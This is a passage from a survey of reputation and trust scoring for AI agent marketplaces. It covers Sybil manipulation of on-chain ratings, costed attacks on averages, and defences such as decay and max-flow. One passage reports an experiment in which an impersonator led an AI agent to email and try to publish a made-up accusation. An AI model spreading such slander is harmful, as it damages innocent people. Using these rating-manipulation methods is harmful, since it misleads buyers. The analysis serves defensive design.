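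Selecting records by tag helps only if reviewers use the tag in the same way. The 19 values tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher. Some reviewers apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Quicknode calculates its own score using only values from 0 to 100 with tags from an approved list. This filter removes the revenue figures but doesn't identify which scale each reviewer used.

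Few records contain any sign that the reviewer had used the agent. Reviewers can link to a file that cites a payment or a task, but the contract doesn't require or check this. On each blockchain, more than 98% of records cited neither. On Base, 770 records cited a payment, but 92.6% of those came from reviewers whom Xiong and colleagues flagged as coordinated, the same proportion as among records with no evidence.

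The researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid with a signed transfer of the digital dollar USDC, a type of payment that agents commonly accept. Only 6.2% had, and they had written 5.1% of the feedback, so almost none of the feedback can be matched to a purchase. The other reviewers may still have used the agents, since they could have paid from a different account, paid in another way or tested a free service.

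### The price of a better average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants to change the average to *T* by adding one rating, *x*. The new average is (*nm* + *x*) / (*n* + 1), so the attacker needs

*x* = (*n* + 1)*T* − *nm*

If an agent has nine ratings with an average of 40, one rating of 10 × 90 − 9 × 40 = 540 raises its average to 90. The contract accepts positive or negative values as large as 10³⁸, so even a large number of honest ratings can't effectively protect an average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

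A scoring service can prevent this by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker then needs several top ratings. With *k* of them, the average is (*nm* + 100*k*) / (*n* + *k*), which reaches *T* when

*k* ≥ *n*(*T* − *m*) / (100 − *T*)

The agent with nine ratings now needs 9 × 50 / 10 = 45 top ratings, which would cost about 12 cents on Base. Most agents need far fewer because they have few ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that one top rating was enough to bring the median rated agent to an average of 90.

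Lowering an agent's average from *m* to *T* takes *n*(*m* − *T*) / *T* ratings of zero, where *n* is the number of ratings it already has. For an agent with 100 ratings, raising the average from 80 to 90 takes 100 top ratings, but lowering it from 90 to 80 takes only 13 zeros. Slander therefore takes far fewer ratings than praise near the top of the scale, where most of the scores are. Even the agent with 1,552 ratings would fall below 90 after 171 zeros, which would cost 46 cents at Base's prices. One account could post them all, since the contract doesn't limit how often a reviewer can rate the same agent. On Base, one reviewer had rated a single agent 1,181 times.

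Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a rating with the payments agents had received. Among agents on Base to which they could attribute payments, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a rating, but this ratio exaggerates the attacker's gain because it counts everything the agent had been paid rather than the extra income from one more rating. The study also doesn't establish that buyers relied on the scores.

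But a rating is so cheap that even a small effect makes a fake one worthwhile. Jin and colleagues found that the average agent payment on Base was 5.5 cents. A seller who takes the money and delivers nothing profits from a $0.0027 fake rating if it has more than a 5% chance of bringing in one extra sale.

### Reviewers with the same funder

A new blockchain account usually needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer's account and grouped reviewers who had the same first funder. If one reviewer had funded another, both went into the same group. The flagged shares of 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% come from this grouping.

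A shared funder suggests that one person controls the accounts but does not prove it. A cryptocurrency exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and a platform might cover its users' first fees. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts, but exchanges often pay from ordinary accounts. The method can also miss Sybils, because an attacker can fund each account from a different source.

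The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence in some cases:

- On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more.
- On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, which was 74% of all feedback on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70.
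- On Ethereum, nine accounts with the same funder wrote 90 records about just three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

The 80 accounts on Base almost certainly belonged to one operator. The funding rule alone would have missed them because a smart contract had funded them.

It is less clear how many of the flagged reviewers meant to deceive anyone. A score of 70 is an odd way to promote an agent. For BSC agents with feedback from both flagged and other reviewers, removing the flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 9 points. On Base, the median score barely changed. Promotion seems more likely on Ethereum, where removing the flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 11 points, and by 16 for agents with a valid file and a declared endpoint.

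Honest services can also post a lot of feedback from very few accounts. In Liu's data on the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, one account had written 645 of the 980 feedback records. That account appears to belong to an automated service that checks whether agents are online.

A buyer can tell that the average is misleading without knowing the reviewers' motives. If an honest monitoring service uses 20 accounts, a simple average counts its one opinion 20 times.

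### Choosing which reviewers to believe

The designers never intended the raw average to serve as a trust score. They warn in the standard's text that Sybils can inflate the reputation of fake agents. They describe the standard's contribution as making feedback public in a common format, and they expect others to build systems that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised their paper after its comments. They acknowledge the designers' intent but reply that those systems do not exist yet.

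The designers' defence is reasonable for the contract itself. If a buyer counts only reviews from ten reviewers it chose, ten thousand Sybils can't change the result. GnuPG's classic rule similarly protects a user from strangers' signatures.

But the buyer's ten reviewers have probably never rated the agent it wants to hire. OB-David found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewers. In Aspern's data, 92% of the agents with any ratings had exactly one reviewer. The buyer therefore has to decide whether to believe a reviewer it doesn't know, perhaps by asking what other reviewers think of that one. The missing system would then be a transitive trust score, which would need to solve the Sybil and spy problems that EigenTrust left open.

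The registry currently has little data for computing a transitive trust score. OB-David found that registered agents rarely rated each other and that most feedback came from ordinary accounts. Some of those accounts may belong to unregistered AI agents, but a chain of trust can't pass through reviewers whom nobody has rated.

Combining the registries of several blockchains would add ratings, but their scores don't agree. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base and found no significant correlation between the agents' scores on the two blockchains. They warn that sharing scores now would spread manipulation from the weakest blockchain to the others.

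Judging reviewers by their records also works only if they keep using the same public account. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal for more private credentials, points out that anyone can link a client's interactions and perhaps work out its trading patterns.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations, which they have not tested. Each would help, but each leaves attackers an opening:

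| Recommendation | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| Define one standard test for whether an agent is active, and hide agents that fail it | Keep a trivial service online |
| Give every tag a fixed unit and range | Post false ratings within the range |
| Replace the average with a median or trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's influence | Use more accounts |
| Require evidence of a payment or a completed task | Pay its own Sybils |
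| Make it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it | Attack wherever the cost is set too low |
| Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and limit each group's influence | Fund each account from a different source |

A median would stop the attack that uses one extreme value, but it would do little to protect agents with few ratings. Rated agents on Base had 4.3 feedback records on average. If an agent has four honest ratings, five fake ratings of 100 make its median 100 and cost 1.4 cents in total fees. Limiting each account to one rating would force the attacker to use five accounts, which is still cheap.

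Requiring a payment would be a stronger check if the contract could confirm whom the reviewer had paid. On Base, however, 669 feedback records cited an identifiable payment, and 668 of those payments went to the same account, which belonged to a marketplace that holds customers' money until a job is finished. The payment alone therefore did not show which agent the customer had hired. The marketplace's records would have to link each payment to a job, and the job to a registered agent.

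Grouping reviewers by funder could also give honest reviewers too little weight. If a thousand unrelated customers of one exchange shared one vote, an attacker with accounts at five small exchanges could outvote them.

The fifth recommendation most directly addresses the low cost of manipulation. A reviewer might have to put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating, or a rating might count for more when the reviewer has paid the agent more. But few customers would risk a deposit to review a five-cent purchase. Zhang and colleagues instead use a network of trust to limit how much money buyers can lose.

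## Scores that fade with distance and time: MeritRank, AgentRank-UC and TrustFlow

Some designers accept that Sybils will get into a trust graph and try to limit what the Sybils gain, mainly through decay. The evidence comes from simulations in which the designers also chose the attackers, but a real attacker would look for whatever the simulations left out.

### MeritRank's compromise

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that a reputation system can be at most two of three things: *generalizable* (able to score any kind of contribution), *trustless* (independent of any particular trusted party) and *Sybil-resistant* (able to prevent unfair gains from extra identities).

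The paper supports the conjecture with examples rather than a proof. A trusted party that checks identities can score any kind of work, but everyone then depends on it. Cryptographic proofs need no trusted party and can show that a computer stored a file, but they can't show that a translation is good. Ratings by other participants cover any kind of work and need no central party, but Sybils can fake them.

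MeritRank uses participants' ratings and aims for *Sybil tolerance*, which limits what an attacker can gain from Sybils instead of preventing any gain. The gain is the total score of the attacker's Sybils divided by the score the attacker earned through honest work. A system is Sybil-tolerant if this ratio stays below some constant *c*, however many Sybils the attacker adds.

### A chain of fakes and a crowd of fakes

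Suppose agent X has a score of 0.8, and trust halves with each further step. X creates ten Sybils in a chain, each trusting the next completely. The first scores 0.4, the second 0.2, and the tenth less than 0.001. The Sybils' combined score stays below 0.8 however long the chain gets.

X does much better by trusting a hundred Sybils directly and completely. Each is one step from X, so each scores 0.4. Distance decay lowers the scores of Sybils further down a chain, but it doesn't limit the total score X can pass on by rating many Sybils directly. To limit that total, the system has to make X divide its trust among everyone it rates, as EigenTrust does.

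| X's Sybils | Highest score | Lowest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in a chain | 0.4 | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| A hundred side by side, trust not divided | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |
| A hundred side by side, trust divided | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

Broad attacks also work better against PageRank. *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (2011) found that an attack promotes a page most when all the attacking pages link directly to it, and that any more organised structure weakens the attack.

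Some designs for AI agents still limit only depth. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) halves trust at each step and ignores paths longer than four steps. However, it doesn't divide trust, and it counts every path as independent evidence. In the paper's tests, five fake identities reached a trust score of 0.48 out of 1, and a ring of twenty reached 0.998. The main defence is a fee for each identity, which came to 0.0002 bitcoin for the ring of twenty.

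### How MeritRank limits the gain

MeritRank modifies existing scores that start from an observer, such as those based on random walks. It divides each participant's ratings so that they add up to 1, then applies up to three kinds of decay:

- *Transitivity decay* stops the walk with probability α at each new step.
- *Connectivity decay* multiplies a participant's score by 1 − β if too large a share of the walks that reach it pass through one other participant.
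- *Epoch decay* reduces older scores or ratings by a fraction that depends on γ in each period.

Transitivity decay produces the bound. Once a walk reaches the attacker, it has a 1 − α chance of taking another step, a (1 − α)² chance of taking two, and so on. If the score counts visits, the Sybils can receive at most (1 − α)/α visits on average each time a walk reaches the attacker. When α is 0.4, a value used in the experiments, this limit is 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1.5. The Sybils can therefore gain at most 1.5 times the attacker's honest score, however many Sybils there are.

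This protection also limits how far honest recommendations can spread. With α at 0.4, a walk takes only 1.5 steps on average, so the scores mostly reflect the opinions of the observer's immediate contacts. This may not reduce accuracy much. *CAT* (2025), a neural network that predicts trust between users, worked best when it combined information only from immediate neighbours. But this is weak evidence that distant opinions are worthless, because such networks also tend to blur the differences between users when they draw on more distant ones.

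Connectivity decay targets Sybils that are reached through a single participant. All walks to X's Sybils pass through X, so a β of 0.5 would halve their scores. It would also halve the score of an honest newcomer with one recommender, and most rated agents in the ERC-8004 registries have only one reviewer. An attacker can avoid the penalty by earning its record under two names, with different customers, and having both endorse the Sybils. About half the walks to the Sybils then pass through each name, which is too few to trigger a threshold of, say, 80%.

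Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks on the forum of MakerDAO, an online organisation that runs a cryptocurrency. They built a graph of 2,057 participants and 35,853 links from three years of posts, likes, replies and votes. The attacker, chosen at random from the ten most reputable participants, repeated the attack every week after week 20. This test is fairly demanding because such an attacker has a lot of trust to pass to Sybils.

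Transitivity decay limited the gain, and adding connectivity decay reduced it further. The paper states that the gain disappears when β is 0, but in its formula a β of 0 means no penalty, so this is probably a misprint. Nasrulin and colleagues prefer connectivity decay because it changed the scores less. But they measured only how far scores moved from their values without decay, not whether they became more or less accurate.

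The bound also holds only at a single moment. If X's Sybils cheat their customers and vanish, X can direct its trust to a new set, unless the cheating lowers X's own score. Distance decay does little to prevent laundering either, because laundering needs only one intermediary. With α at 0.4, a respected agent that endorses a single dishonest partner passes on 60% of its score.

### AgentRank-UC: popularity and performance

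AgentRank-UC, the ranking proposed in *Internet 3.0*, combines two scores for each AI agent. The usage score is high if heavily used agents often call the agent. The competence score also takes into account how those calls went, with credit for success and quality and deductions for delay, cost and risk. Both scores come from a calculation like PageRank's, in which recent calls count for more. If *x* is an agent's usage score and *y* its competence score, its rank is proportional to

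*x*ᵖ × *y*¹⁻ᵖ

Here *p* sets the balance between the two, from competence alone at 0 to usage alone at 1. Because the formula multiplies the scores, an agent can make up for bad performance with popularity less easily than it could under an average.

One experiment simulated 100 agents, including a ring of 5 to 10 that mostly called each other. The ring's members were mediocre, and a little slower and riskier than average. After 36 rounds, the ring held these shares of the total rank on three types of task:

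| Method | Ring's share |
|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% |
| Competence only | 8–9% |
| Observed success rates | 6–7% |

Competence alone resisted the ring best, followed by the combined score and then usage alone. In this test, adding usage to competence mostly gave the ring a way to inflate its scores. Competence alone also picked better agents from outside the ring on two of the three tasks.

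The ring also didn't try to inflate its members' competence. They called each other often but reported the results truthfully. Under the proposal, the caller reports whether a call succeeded, so a real ring would report every internal call as a success. To catch such lies, the proposal suggests auditing 1% to 5% of the links between agents in each period, but the experiment didn't test this. One suggested check compares the two agents' counts of the calls between them, which doesn't help when they are colluding.

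The paper's theorem on Sybils likewise assumes that colluding doesn't raise the ring's competence score. Even then, it guarantees very little. Suppose ten of 100 agents form a ring with 10% of the competence score, the base amount is the same for everyone, *p* is 0.5, and 85% of trust follows the links in each round. The theorem then guarantees only that the ring's share of the rank stays below about 89%.

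Giving every agent the same base amount also keeps newcomers visible, which the paper proves as a fairness property. Sybils get the base amount too, as in *The Trust Fabric*. The experiment held the number of Sybils fixed, so it didn't measure how much an attacker could gain by adding more.

### TrustFlow: a separate score for each topic

A single score lets an agent earn trust in one field and use it in another. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) instead gives each agent a *vector*, a list of numbers describing its reputation across topics. Each link between agents has a topic, taken from the text of their interaction. If agent *i* calls agent *j* about medicine, *i* should pass mainly its medical reputation to *j*.

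The update for agent *j* is

*R*ⱼ = *α* Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*(*R*ᵢ, *e*ᵢⱼ) + (1 − *α*) *T*ⱼ + *C*ⱼ

*R*ᵢ is the reputation of the calling agent *i*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the topic of its interaction with agent *j*, and *f* determines what reputation passes from *i* to *j*. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ divide *i*'s trust among the agents it calls and add up to 1. *T*ⱼ is a base amount derived from *j*'s own public content, and *C*ⱼ adds outside evidence, such as the standing of *j*'s website. In TrustFlow, α is the share of trust that continues, normally 0.85, whereas in MeritRank it is the chance of stopping.

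The scores settle because each round shrinks any differences between them. Suppose two computers start with different scores for every agent. The base amounts and outside evidence are the same on both computers, so they cancel out. The function *f* is meant never to enlarge a difference, and dividing trust among several agents doesn't increase the total difference. Multiplying by 0.85 therefore leaves at most 85% of the difference after one round and less than 4% after twenty. This proves that everyone will arrive at the same scores, though the scores could still be wrong.

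The separation between topics can leak. In the version of *f* with the best results on the main test network, the sender's reputation is projected onto the topic of the interaction. Take an agent with 0.8 in medicine and 0.1 in finance:

- For a purely medical job, it passes on 0.8 in medicine.
- For a purely financial job, it passes on 0.1 in finance.
- For a mixed job with topic (0.6, 0.8), the match is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.56. It passes on 0.56 × (0.6, 0.8), or about 0.34 in medicine and 0.45 in finance.

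Before any division or decay, the mixed job creates more than four times as much financial trust as the sender has. An attacker could exploit this by choosing jobs that mix an easy topic with a valuable one. Another version of *f* multiplies each part of the reputation by the square of the matching part of the topic. It would pass on only 0.29 and 0.06, but it gave less relevant search results in the test.

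### TrustFlow's attack tests

Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 simulated agents in eight fields, using ten search queries. The score was the percentage of top-five results that were agents working in the right field. The ten queries gave 50 such results in total, so each counted for two percentage points.

| Attack | What the attackers did | Results in the right field |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% |
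| Sybils in another field | Two finance agents boosted each other and spammed five well-connected agents with calls | 78% |
| Sybils in the same field | Two medical agents did the same with four medical targets | 74% |
| Laundering | A malicious agent boosted a clean one, which passed trust to a well-connected one | 78% |
| Ring | Five finance agents boosted each other in a loop | 80% |

A malicious medical agent at the top of a medical search would count as a correct result, so these numbers don't show whether TrustFlow kept bad agents out. This way of scoring may be why the ring appeared to improve the system, since its members really were finance agents. The attackers' rankings are better evidence. In one test, two malicious agents ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50.

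But the attackers had little chance to rank highly. A link passes trust from the caller to the agent it calls, so calling well-connected agents gave those agents trust and left the attackers with less. The laundering test has the same flaw, because trust went from the malicious agent to the clean one. Laundering requires a respected agent to endorse a dishonest one. Seliuchenko explains that the malicious agent didn't benefit because reputation flows downstream, but the test had placed that agent upstream.

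Topic scores are still a good idea. Tomašev and colleagues' delegation paper similarly proposes replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials for particular kinds of work. But in TrustFlow, an excellent translator passes translation trust to every agent it calls about translation, even if it chose them carelessly.

Keeping topics separate also requires much more data. In TrustFlow's tests, increasing the number of links with known topics from 70 to 156 raised the share of relevant results from 68% to 78%, when counting only each agent's main field. If the average rated agent's feedback on Base were divided among eight topics, each topic would have about half a record.

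### What time decay removes

Old praise can mislead, especially when an operator can change the model behind an agent's name. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) describes a simulation in which a user built a high reputation and then began to commit fraud. A score that favoured recent ratings fell quickly. As with any average, giving recent data more weight made the rankings in AgentRank-UC's tests quicker to respond but less stable. When a popular agent suddenly became worse, its rank fell faster with a half-life of four rounds than with one of sixteen.

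Time decay also removes old warnings. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working rating service for agents and the tools they use. Ratings in Cairn lose half their weight every three days, and an agent's score drifts back towards 0.5, the score of an unrated agent. By Cairn's formula, an agent with ten fresh ratings of zero scores 0.18. If nobody rates it again, it scores 0.28 after three days, 0.44 after nine and 0.48 after twelve. Waiting two weeks therefore helps a cheat nearly as much as taking a new name.

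Something similar happened in Chard and colleagues' simulations. Agents that turned bad got little work once others had rated them poorly. Then the ratings faded, other agents hired them again, and the system needed new evidence of cheating to detect them again. With a strict filter that gave work only to trusted agents, detection almost stopped, because nobody hired the suspects and so there was no new evidence. On a combined measure of missed cheats and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, detection scored 0.07 with the filter and 1.00 when agents chose partners at random.

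*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a better kind of decay, which lowers confidence in a score but leaves the score itself unchanged. An agent with 18 good ratings out of 20 would later count as having 9 out of 10, which is still 90%. Old warnings would no longer fade to a neutral score on their own, but an attacker could overturn them more easily as they aged. After three half-lives, an agent's ten bad ratings would weigh as much as 1.25 new ones, so three fake good ratings would raise its score to 3/4.25, or 71%. Without decay, the same three would raise it only to 23%.

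Decay also favours whoever is most active. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a trust score for *skills*, which are packages that give agents new abilities. A skill that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.35 after 90 days without maintenance and to 0.14 after 180. That makes sense for software that needs security updates, but a small, finished program would lose its score even if nothing was wrong with it. Its author could prevent this by publishing trivial updates, but an attacker could keep a score high the same way.

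Fake activity is usually cheaper than real activity. Suppose an honest agent gets one genuine rating a day, and ratings lose half their weight every 30 days. After ten years, its whole record weighs only as much as 44 new ratings. At the prices Xiong and colleagues found on Base, an attacker could post 44 ratings for about 12 cents.

MeritRank's experiments support this concern. The attacker gained least without epoch decay, and gained more as decay got stronger. Nasrulin and colleagues explain that decay gives new feedback more weight, which helps an attacker who can add new Sybils in every period. They call the result surprising and advise caution with time decay.

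A system could let praise fade quickly and keep warnings longer. Cheats would then have to wait longer for their records to clear, but false accusations would last longer too.

### When a warning is a weapon

TrustFlow can include *negative edges*, which are flags for spam, malice or poor work. They subtract from an agent's reputation, with more weight for serious accusations and for reporters with good reputations. If β is the strength of negative edges relative to positive ones, the scores are certain to settle when

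*α*(1 + *β*) < 1

With α at 0.85, β must stay below about 0.18. Seliuchenko uses 0.15, which makes α(1 + β) equal to 0.9775. When the simulation flagged two malicious agents, their reputations fell by 60% to 66% and the ranks of legitimate agents didn't change, but the test included no false flags.

A false flag could do a lot of harm. The proof that the scores converge assumes that each reporter's flags add up to 1, separately from its endorsements. A reporter with a reputation of 1 that flags only one rival therefore takes 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13 from that rival's score in each round. An equally respected agent that divides its trust equally among ten others gives each 0.085. One false reporter can cancel the support of one and a half such agents, and the spies that defeated EigenTrust would have enough reputation to do this.

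Distrust is also hard to pass along a chain. *Personalized Search* (2015) lists three conclusions A could draw if A distrusts B and B distrusts C: trust C, distrust C, or ignore B's opinion. If A trusts C, an attacker could create an obviously dishonest Sybil and have it denounce the agent the attacker wants to promote. If A distrusts C, even a discredited agent could ruin others' reputations. Ignoring B is the safest choice, and TrustFlow comes close to it by raising any negative reputation to zero.

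Rappler, a news site, reports that some sellers of artificial links, which were meant to raise a client's position in Google's results, also aimed such links at the client's competitors to make those sites look like the cheats. The US Small Business Administration warns of this attack in *How to Protect Your Small Business from a Negative SEO Attack*. Google writes in *Disavow links to your site* that it works hard to prevent outsiders from harming a site in this way, but that incoming links can still count against a site in some circumstances. It lets owners disown links they don't want. An agent market that penalised suspicious praise would be open to the same attack, because a rival could supply the praise.

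An honest agent can also spread slander by mistake. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher impersonated an AI agent's owner and gave the agent a made-up accusation against someone. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and tried to publish it on Moltbook. If other agents gave its warnings more weight because of its good record, the slander would be more effective.

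Requiring several independent accusers helps only while most raters are honest. In Cairn's simulations, agents that gave everyone a zero caused almost no false alarms while they were a minority, but as they approached half of all agents, the system began to flag nearly every honest agent as bad. An attacker can create that many agents where new identities are easy to make.

Larsen and Moghaddam avoid slander by allowing only positive ratings, so a cheated customer can withdraw its own endorsement but can't warn anyone else.

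## Trust capped by what has been put at risk: Advogato, Bazaar, Anduin and AgentValve

Some designs use decay to weaken a recommendation as it passes along a chain or ages. Others give every trust link a limited capacity and score a stranger by the maximum flow from the observer to that stranger.

### Drawing the cut

Zhang and colleagues give an example much like this one. A and C are honest, and an attacker runs B and four Sybils. A and C each trust B up to 10 units, A trusts C up to 50, and B trusts each Sybil up to 1,000. Trust from A can reach a Sybil through B directly, which carries up to 10 units, or through C and then B, which carries up to another 10. The maximum flow from A to any Sybil is therefore 20, even though B's link to each Sybil could carry 1,000.

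The two links into B form a *cut*, meaning that without them no route would lead from A to the attacker. All flow to the attacker has to cross the cut, so it can't exceed the cut's capacity. The attacker can add 10,000 Sybils, or raise the links among them to a million, and the cut still carries 20. The attacker can get more only through its attack edges, by winning more trust from A or C or by fooling another honest agent.

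But the flow to *each* Sybil is 20. If A lets every agent handle as many dollars as its score, the four Sybils can take $80 between them. Levien's *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004) shows that any rule for judging candidates one at a time has this kind of weakness. An attacker who takes over enough members to admit one newcomer can use them to admit any number of Sybils, as under the vouching rules Douceur analysed.

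The Sybils therefore have to share the 20 units. A system can compute one flow to everybody at once, or use up capacity as people trade.

### Advogato and its successors

Levien computed one flow for all members of Advogato, a community site for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified each other, and the computation started from a fixed trust seed. A member's capacity fell with distance from the seed. Each accepted member used up one unit and could pass on the rest, so an attacker who fooled a member with a capacity of 3 could get at most two accounts accepted.

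Levien reports very little spam or abuse on the site and calls this strong anecdotal evidence. It is hard to know how much the metric contributed, since attackers had little to gain from posting on a small developers' forum. He also says that the metric limits how many hostile members get in but does not identify them.

Later designs used friendships as the links, because attackers can create identities much faster than they can make friends. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which every participant sends a long route through the friendship graph and accepts another participant if their routes meet. Routes that enter an honest member by the same link always leave by the same link, so all the routes that cross one attack edge merge, and only a limited number of Sybils can register along them. In a simulated network of a million users, that number was nearly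 2,000 per attack edge. *SybilLimit*, an improved version by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced it to about ten.

Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, reduced the attacker's gain to about one bogus vote per attack edge. Their system, SumUp, counts votes on items such as news stories. A trusted vote collector hands out roughly as many tickets as there are honest votes to collect. Each member who receives tickets keeps one and passes the rest outwards, and a link's capacity is one more than the number of tickets that crossed it. Links near the collector can therefore carry many votes, and distant links only one.

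In tests on real social networks, SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes when under 1% of honest users voted. On Digg, a news site that ranked stories by votes, it flagged hundreds of popular articles as suspicious. Tran and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged that at least half of the flagged articles showed strong evidence of Sybil attacks.

An attacker close to the collector can cast far more than one vote per attack edge. SumUp therefore penalises every link on the path to a vote that the collector reports as bogus. It penalises the whole path because the voter may be a disposable Sybil. As a result, honest members who connect the attacker to the collector also lose some capacity.

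### When honest people are poorly connected

These friendship-based defences work well only if honest users have many links to each other and few to the attacker. Yu and colleagues tested three large social networks and found them well connected, because within 10 to 20 steps a random walk's position no longer depended on where it started.

Alvisi, Clement and colleagues later reviewed this and other evidence in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* and concluded that real networks do not appear to meet the assumptions. People form tight communities with relatively few links between them. To an observer in one community, a distant honest community can look much like a cluster of Sybils because few links lead to either. Experiments with fake profiles had also shown that a fair share of strangers accept friend requests, so attack edges may not be scarce. On the social network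 RenRen, even very crude attacks seemed to defeat the best defences.

The arithmetic of the cut holds in a network of any shape. But if only a few links lead to an honest community, a limit strict enough to keep out Sybils will also keep out most of that community. Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommend the more modest goal of giving each user a ranked list of the identities it has most reason to trust, without trying to classify everyone else.

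AI agents have no friendships to draw on. They do pay each other, and a payment costs more than a click.

### Bazaar: links made from past sales

Bazaar, designed in 2011 for sites like eBay, builds its links from completed sales. Post, Shah and Mislove's *Bazaar* describes a version in which two traders who have completed sales of $5 and $10 with each other have a link of $15. Before a new sale, the site computes the maximum flow between buyer and seller, and flags the sale if the flow is less than the price.

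Bazaar weighs fraud by value, unlike eBay's scores. On eBay, one seller made more from two fraudulent sales than from hundreds of honest ones, yet the frauds added only two bad ratings to a long good record. Bazaar also puts capacity *on hold* while a sale is open. If a £100 sale uses up all the flow between a seller and a group of buyers, the seller can't take another £100 from them until the first buyer finds out whether the goods arrive. Without holds, a seller could take many orders at once and disappear before the first complaint.

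Post and colleagues simulated Bazaar on 90 days of eBay's British sales in five categories, covering more than 8 million auctions. It would have flagged over £164,000 worth of auctions that ended in negative feedback, and would rarely have affected honest traders. Not all of those auctions were frauds, since a buyer may also complain about a parcel lost in the post.

Bazaar caps the amount a trader can defraud others of at the value of the valid trades it has taken part in, however many accounts it opens. This limits the loss, but fraud can still be profitable. Suppose a seller delivers goods for £500 that cost it £450. It has made a £50 profit and can now defraud others of up to £500. A cap deters a long deception only if it rises more slowly than the cost of earning the trading record, and this seller made money while earning its record. Purchases also raise the cap, so a fraudster could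 get the same £500 cap by buying £500 of goods and reselling them at a small loss.

### Anduin's three ratings

Anduin, published in November 2026, applies maximum flow to the payments that AI agents have already made, so nobody has to leave a rating or put down a deposit. Its data are the 66 million payments that Ramji and colleagues collected from x402, a protocol that programs use to pay for web services.

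A buyer's trust reaches an unfamiliar provider in three steps: first to a provider the buyer already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and finally to the unfamiliar provider. Each link's capacity normally depends on how much the customer has paid the provider in the past 90 days.

Suppose A has paid a weather service $4 and is considering D, a provider it has never used. Two other agents have used both. One has paid the weather service $8 and D $8, and the other has paid each of them $1. Anduin can rate D in three ways:

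- The *flow rating* is the ordinary maximum flow. A's own link to the weather service carries only $4, so D scores 4.
- The *sum rating* works out the flow through each fellow customer separately and adds the results. The first customer contributes 4, the second contributes 1, and D scores 5.
- The *amplified rating* multiplies A's link by the number of fellow customers who use both providers, which is two here, and then computes one flow. A's link now carries $8, and D scores 8.

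The flow rating is the strictest, since no provider can score more than the buyer has spent with all its known providers. This cap also makes it a poor guide, because many candidates tie at the maximum, as happened for 78% of buyers. The other two ratings are higher for a provider that has several customers in common with the buyer.

A theorem limits all three. An attacker promoting its own provider can invent customers (Sybils) and have them pay that provider any amount, because the money comes back. But the Sybils affect A's ratings only if they have also paid a provider that A already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back if an honest business runs the provider. The links from A's known providers to the Sybils form a cut whose capacity is the total the attacker paid those providers. If that total is $50, the attacker's provider can score at most 50, however many Sybils it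 used.

### The price of first place

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on buyers who later paid a provider they had never used, checking how often each method ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to get its own provider to the top of every buyer's list, or into the top 25 of every list.

| Method | Buyer's next choice ranked first | Cost of first place for all buyers | Cost of every top 25 |
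|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of fellow customers (*collaborative filtering*) | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow rating | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum rating | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating needs only existing payment records, yet it predicted buyers' choices about as well as collaborative filtering and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. For an attacker who only wants a place in the top 25, it cost 11 times as much.

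The paper's highest headline accuracy, 23.6%, comes from a version that uses the logarithms of the amounts paid. That version may well be cheaper to attack, but Ramji and colleagues did not measure the cost. Logarithms shrink large payments more than small ones, so 95 Sybils that have each paid five cents, a total of $4.75 plus fees, could match an honest customer who has paid $100.

Counting the days on which a customer paid, instead of the amount, raised accuracy to 25.5%. Forging such a record takes time more than money, so this method is hard to compare with the others. Time may be a weak obstacle, though, because an attacker can build records for a thousand Sybils over the same days.

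These figures cover only 0.6% of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day sample. Of those buyers, 3,656 bought anything in the following month, and 813 of them tried a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. The figures also measure whether Anduin predicted a buyer's choice, which may have been a bad one.

The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total, and capturing first place on all their lists cost 20% of that. But one buyer accounted for $12,612 of the spending, and an attacker could capture first place on that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of what it had spent. An attacker would start with the largest buyer, and Anduin protects large buyers less well than small ones in proportion to their spending.

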